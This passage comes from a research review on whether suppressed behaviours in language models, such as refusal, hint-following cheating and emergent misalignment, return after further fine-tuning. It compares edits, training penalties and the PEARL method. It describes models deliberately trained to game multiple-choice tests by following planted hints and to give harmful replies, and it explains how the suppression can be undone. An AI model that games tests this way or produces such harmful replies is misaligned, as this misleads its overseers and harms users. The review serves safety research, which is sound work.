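In the example, C is (−3, −4) and U·C = −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so training has cancelled none of the edit. In the actual runs, this share averaged 0.09 per cent and never exceeded 0.79 per cent.

However, the training update was on average 2.9 times as large along d as along a random direction. In the Llama models with full removal, where the comparison is simplest, the new row had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the old one. The trained matrices wrote a little along d again, but mostly in response to different inputs than before.

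A small component along d could still have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to it. The best evidence against this is that training completely removed SOLAR's brevity even though the recovery ratio in the supervised brevity runs never exceeded 0.001. Across all 20 runs, the recovery ratio correlated weakly with the return of the behaviour (0.23, not statistically significant), but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

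The evidence is weaker for refusal, since Glass and colleagues didn't test whether the recovered refusals still depend on d. They also measured only the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, so neither figure would reflect changes to the token embeddings or to the parts of attention that read from the residual stream. The results suggest that the models work around the edit, but don't show whether the workaround existed before the further training. If it did, a user instruction might have been able to trigger it.

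For anyone who releases an edited model, inspecting the weights is not enough to confirm that a behaviour is still suppressed, because the behaviour can return almost completely even when the edit is almost perfectly intact.

### Where a behaviour can go

Experiments on edited facts give cleaner evidence that an edit can fail even when the edited weights don't change. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed 100 facts in Llama-2-7B with AlphaEdit, one of the fact-editing methods that Xie and colleagues tested with prefixes. They then trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed, so the edited weights kept their exact values. The share of edits that worked still fell from 96 to 72 per cent, and from 100 to 60 per cent when they started with 1,000 edits.

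Cheng and colleagues also report that training all the layers did less damage, leaving 98 per cent of the 100 edits working. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which 48 to 66 per cent of 100 AlphaEdit edits on the same model survived training of all the layers. The comparison between training some and all of the layers is therefore doubtful, but the failures after training only the unedited layers don't depend on that comparison.

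An edited fact can also be lost without the original returning. In one case, the original model's answer for where an engraver worked was Paris, and the edited model's answer was Philadelphia. After further training, the answer was London. A model either refuses or doesn't, so if an edit that suppresses refusal fails, refusal returns. An edit that suppresses a political stance or a persona might fail and leave a new one instead.

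In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) suppressed a behaviour by constraining training rather than editing weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, which also made it misbehave in 40 per cent of replies to unrelated prompts. They linked this wider misbehaviour to 20 internal features at layer 20 and used a penalty during training to hold those features back. At its strongest, the penalty kept the rate of misbehaviour to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of replies became incoherent.

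When training continued beyond one pass through the data, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It still returned when the researchers froze every layer after the twentieth, so its return didn't depend on those layers learning a way around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the layer 20 activations for each new token with the original model's. A fresh search then found other features at the same layer that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept the misbehaviour consistently lower. Training had apparently moved the behaviour onto unpenalised features in that layer. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes a move between layers in the small model DistilBERT, where retraining restored the pruned concept of place names in earlier layers.

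In *BLOCK-EM*, the data kept pushing the model towards the behaviour, which made training likely to create another way of producing it. The data in the experiment by Glass and colleagues pushed only weakly towards refusal, so similar rerouting there is plausible but still a guess.

### Suppressing misbehaviour by training

A developer who expects further training could try to suppress the behaviour more deeply from the start. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this by retraining the model. The researchers first created the misbehaviour themselves, so they knew exactly which data had caused it.

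One kind of model cheats on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, most of which included a planted hint that named a wrong option, and it learned to choose that option. The hint might be a line of grading code, a data field, a claim that a professor had given the answer, or a note styled as a system message. The exploit rate measures how often a model switches to the hinted wrong answer on questions that it answers correctly without the hint.

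To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with hints. Supervised training gave the model correct reasoning and the true answer to imitate. Gradient ascent trained it to make the cheating replies less probable while keeping its answers to ordinary questions. A third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to each question and receives a reward r for each. The reply's advantage is

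A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The true answer earns 1 and the planted answer −1. If three of four replies give the true answer and one gives the planted answer, μ is 0.5, σ is about 0.87, and the advantages are 0.58 for each true answer and −1.73 for the planted one. If all four give the true answer, the rewards don't differ and the group provides nothing to learn from. As a model stops cheating, more and more groups look like this, and GRPO runs out of mistakes to correct.

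The researchers' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), keeps up the supply of mistakes. It works in these steps:

1. The cheating model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers keep the answers in which it cheats.
2. They cut these answers off at random points, which leaves openings that may already be heading for the wrong answer.
3. The model under repair answers each question from scratch and also continues from two of these openings, several times each.
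4. Training applies the GRPO rule within each group of replies, but only to the words that the model has added.

The model therefore practises recovering from a bad answer it has already begun. The forced openings resemble the conversations described earlier in which a model had apparently just lied. In those conversations, the weight edit against lying failed on two of four models. He and colleagues also tested a supervised version, which uses the same openings but follows each with a fixed correction sentence and a good answer for the model to copy.

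### Bringing the misbehaviour back

He and colleagues then tried to reactivate the suppressed behaviour in two ways. Targeted reactivation trains the model on the data that caused the misbehaviour. Ordinary reactivation trains it on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems unrelated to the misbehaviour. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B as percentages. The original model's rate was 26.1 per cent and the cheating model's was 70.3 per cent.

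| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Supervised, bad openings | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

PEARL did best throughout. Calculated with 70.3 as the starting rate, the preservation score after 2,000 cheating examples is 0.71 for PEARL and 0.54 for supervised training. After ordinary training, the scores are 0.97 for PEARL and 0.92 for supervised training. The original model followed hints fairly often even before anyone taught it to cheat. After 2,000 cheating examples, the PEARL model still cheated slightly less than the original, while the others cheated more than it did.

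The result was different on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate was 1.6 per cent after PEARL and 3.9 per cent after plain supervised training, and both rose to about 7.5 per cent after further training on 500 cheating examples. After 2,000 examples, however, the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL model. A lower exploit rate straight after suppression therefore didn't mean the suppression would last longer.

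He and colleagues attribute the success of supervised training to its data, which target the planted hints directly. But supervised training used the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B, where it was the less durable method. Some difference between the two models must also matter, but the experiments don't identify it.

Two other results on Qwen show that the exploit rate alone can be misleading. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.6 per cent, but the model answered only 0.7 per cent of questions with hints correctly, compared with 39.5 per cent of questions without them. It had largely stopped choosing the planted option, but a hint still kept it from giving the right answer. GRPO without a preliminary round of supervised training failed to suppress the exploit, leaving a rate of 74.8 per cent. After ordinary training on mathematics and code, that model's rate fell to 5.2 per cent, close to the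 4.0 per cent for PEARL and 4.5 per cent for supervised training. Training on the worked solutions apparently discouraged cheating by itself, so the low rates on Qwen after ordinary training are weak evidence that any of the suppression had lasted.

### Misbehaviour without a cue

The second kind of model misbehaves without any cue. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, after which 29.5 per cent of its replies to open-ended questions unrelated to code were harmful. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misconduct emergent misalignment. Because there was no cue to target, the team used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers as the suppression data, and an automated judge's score as the reward for GRPO and PEARL.

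For targeted reactivation, the researchers trained the models on the flawed code again. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over three runs. Its first row shows the original model, which had never misbehaved, after the same training. The GRPO and PEARL models had a preliminary round of supervised training.

| Method | Before flawed code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
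|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, bad openings | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

As the first row shows, if suppression had merely returned the model to its original state, 18,000 examples should have brought the rate to about 26 per cent. All four methods kept it lower, so they made the model harder to corrupt than one that had never been corrupted. Another remedy, which trains the model to recognise its own writing, left the rate at 25.7 per cent, about the same as the original model's, although He and colleagues gave it far less data than its inventors used.

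PEARL also generates more replies per question than ordinary GRPO, which could explain its lead. When both methods generated 24 replies per question, with no preliminary round, 1.5 per cent of GRPO's replies were harmful after 18,000 examples, against 0.12 per cent of PEARL's. With eight replies per question, GRPO had reached 3.2 per cent. The extra replies therefore explain some of PEARL's advantage, but the forced openings seem to add to it.

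The judge that scored the replies had also supplied the rewards, so the PEARL model might have learned to get good scores from that judge in particular. Under three other judges, its rate of misbehaviour was also low, at most 1.4 per cent at every stage. On 48 further questions, the supervised method with bad openings initially had a slightly lower rate than PEARL, at 1.2 per cent against 1.6. After training on 18,000 examples of flawed code, its rate was 12.5 per cent and PEARL's was 2.0. The rate immediately after suppression was again a poor predictor of how long the suppression would last.

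Ordinary training reactivated nothing in these models. The supervised model's rate of harmful replies even fell, from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

However, emergent misalignment may be unusually changeable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and He and colleagues found it too weak to study in Qwen3-4B. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to stop it almost at once. When the researchers evened out superficial differences between the good and bad data, the models could go back and forth between misbehaving and behaving. PEARL's results might also depend on such differences, since the suppression data were advice and the reactivation data were code. A low rate of misbehaviour after 18,000 examples also doesn't prove that the misbehaviour is gone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes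 it as unsettled whether this behaviour is removed or suppressed.

### Two designs and a missing test

In one of the two main experiments, Glass and colleagues made a precisely defined edit, so they could check whether training had undone it. But they tried only one amount of each kind of training, and none of it aimed to bring refusal back, so their results can't show how much training an edit can withstand. In the other, He and colleagues increased the training in steps, compared several methods, and included the data most likely to restore the behaviour. But their suppression spread small changes over many weights instead of removing a single component, so a recovery ratio can't be measured. They also didn't test a weight edit, so their results are not evidence that one would last as long as PEARL.

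Another difference is that the models in the refusal experiment had learned to refuse during their original training, whereas He and colleagues had only recently added the cheating. A long-established behaviour might be easier to bring back. In a loosely similar result, *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts already in GPT-2 XL survived further training better than facts that researchers had edited in. The training data could also explain why ordinary training restored refusal but little of the cheating, since OpenOrca contained some refusals and the mathematics and coding solutions presumably contained no planted hints.

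Neither experiment measured whether an instruction could override the edit. The refusal test included no instruction to refuse, and the instruction in the brevity test agreed with the edit. Some of the planted hints come close to an instruction, such as a note that names the intended answer and asks the model to respond accordingly. But the researchers had trained the model to follow these hints, and they report a single exploit rate for all four kinds of hint, so the rate doesn't show how a suppressed model would respond to a plain request to cheat.

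A request for the suppressed behaviour could reveal damage that the existing tests miss. As an invented example using the log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues, suppose that suppression lowers a behaviour's log-odds to −6, further training raises them to −4, and a request adds 3. Without the request, further training raises the behaviour's rate from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, and the suppression seems to have held. With the request, the rate rises from 5 to 27 per cent. The PEARL models gave harmful replies 1 to 2 per cent of the time after further training, which is in the range where this could happen. A researcher could find out by giving every saved version of the model each test prompt with and without a request for the behaviour.
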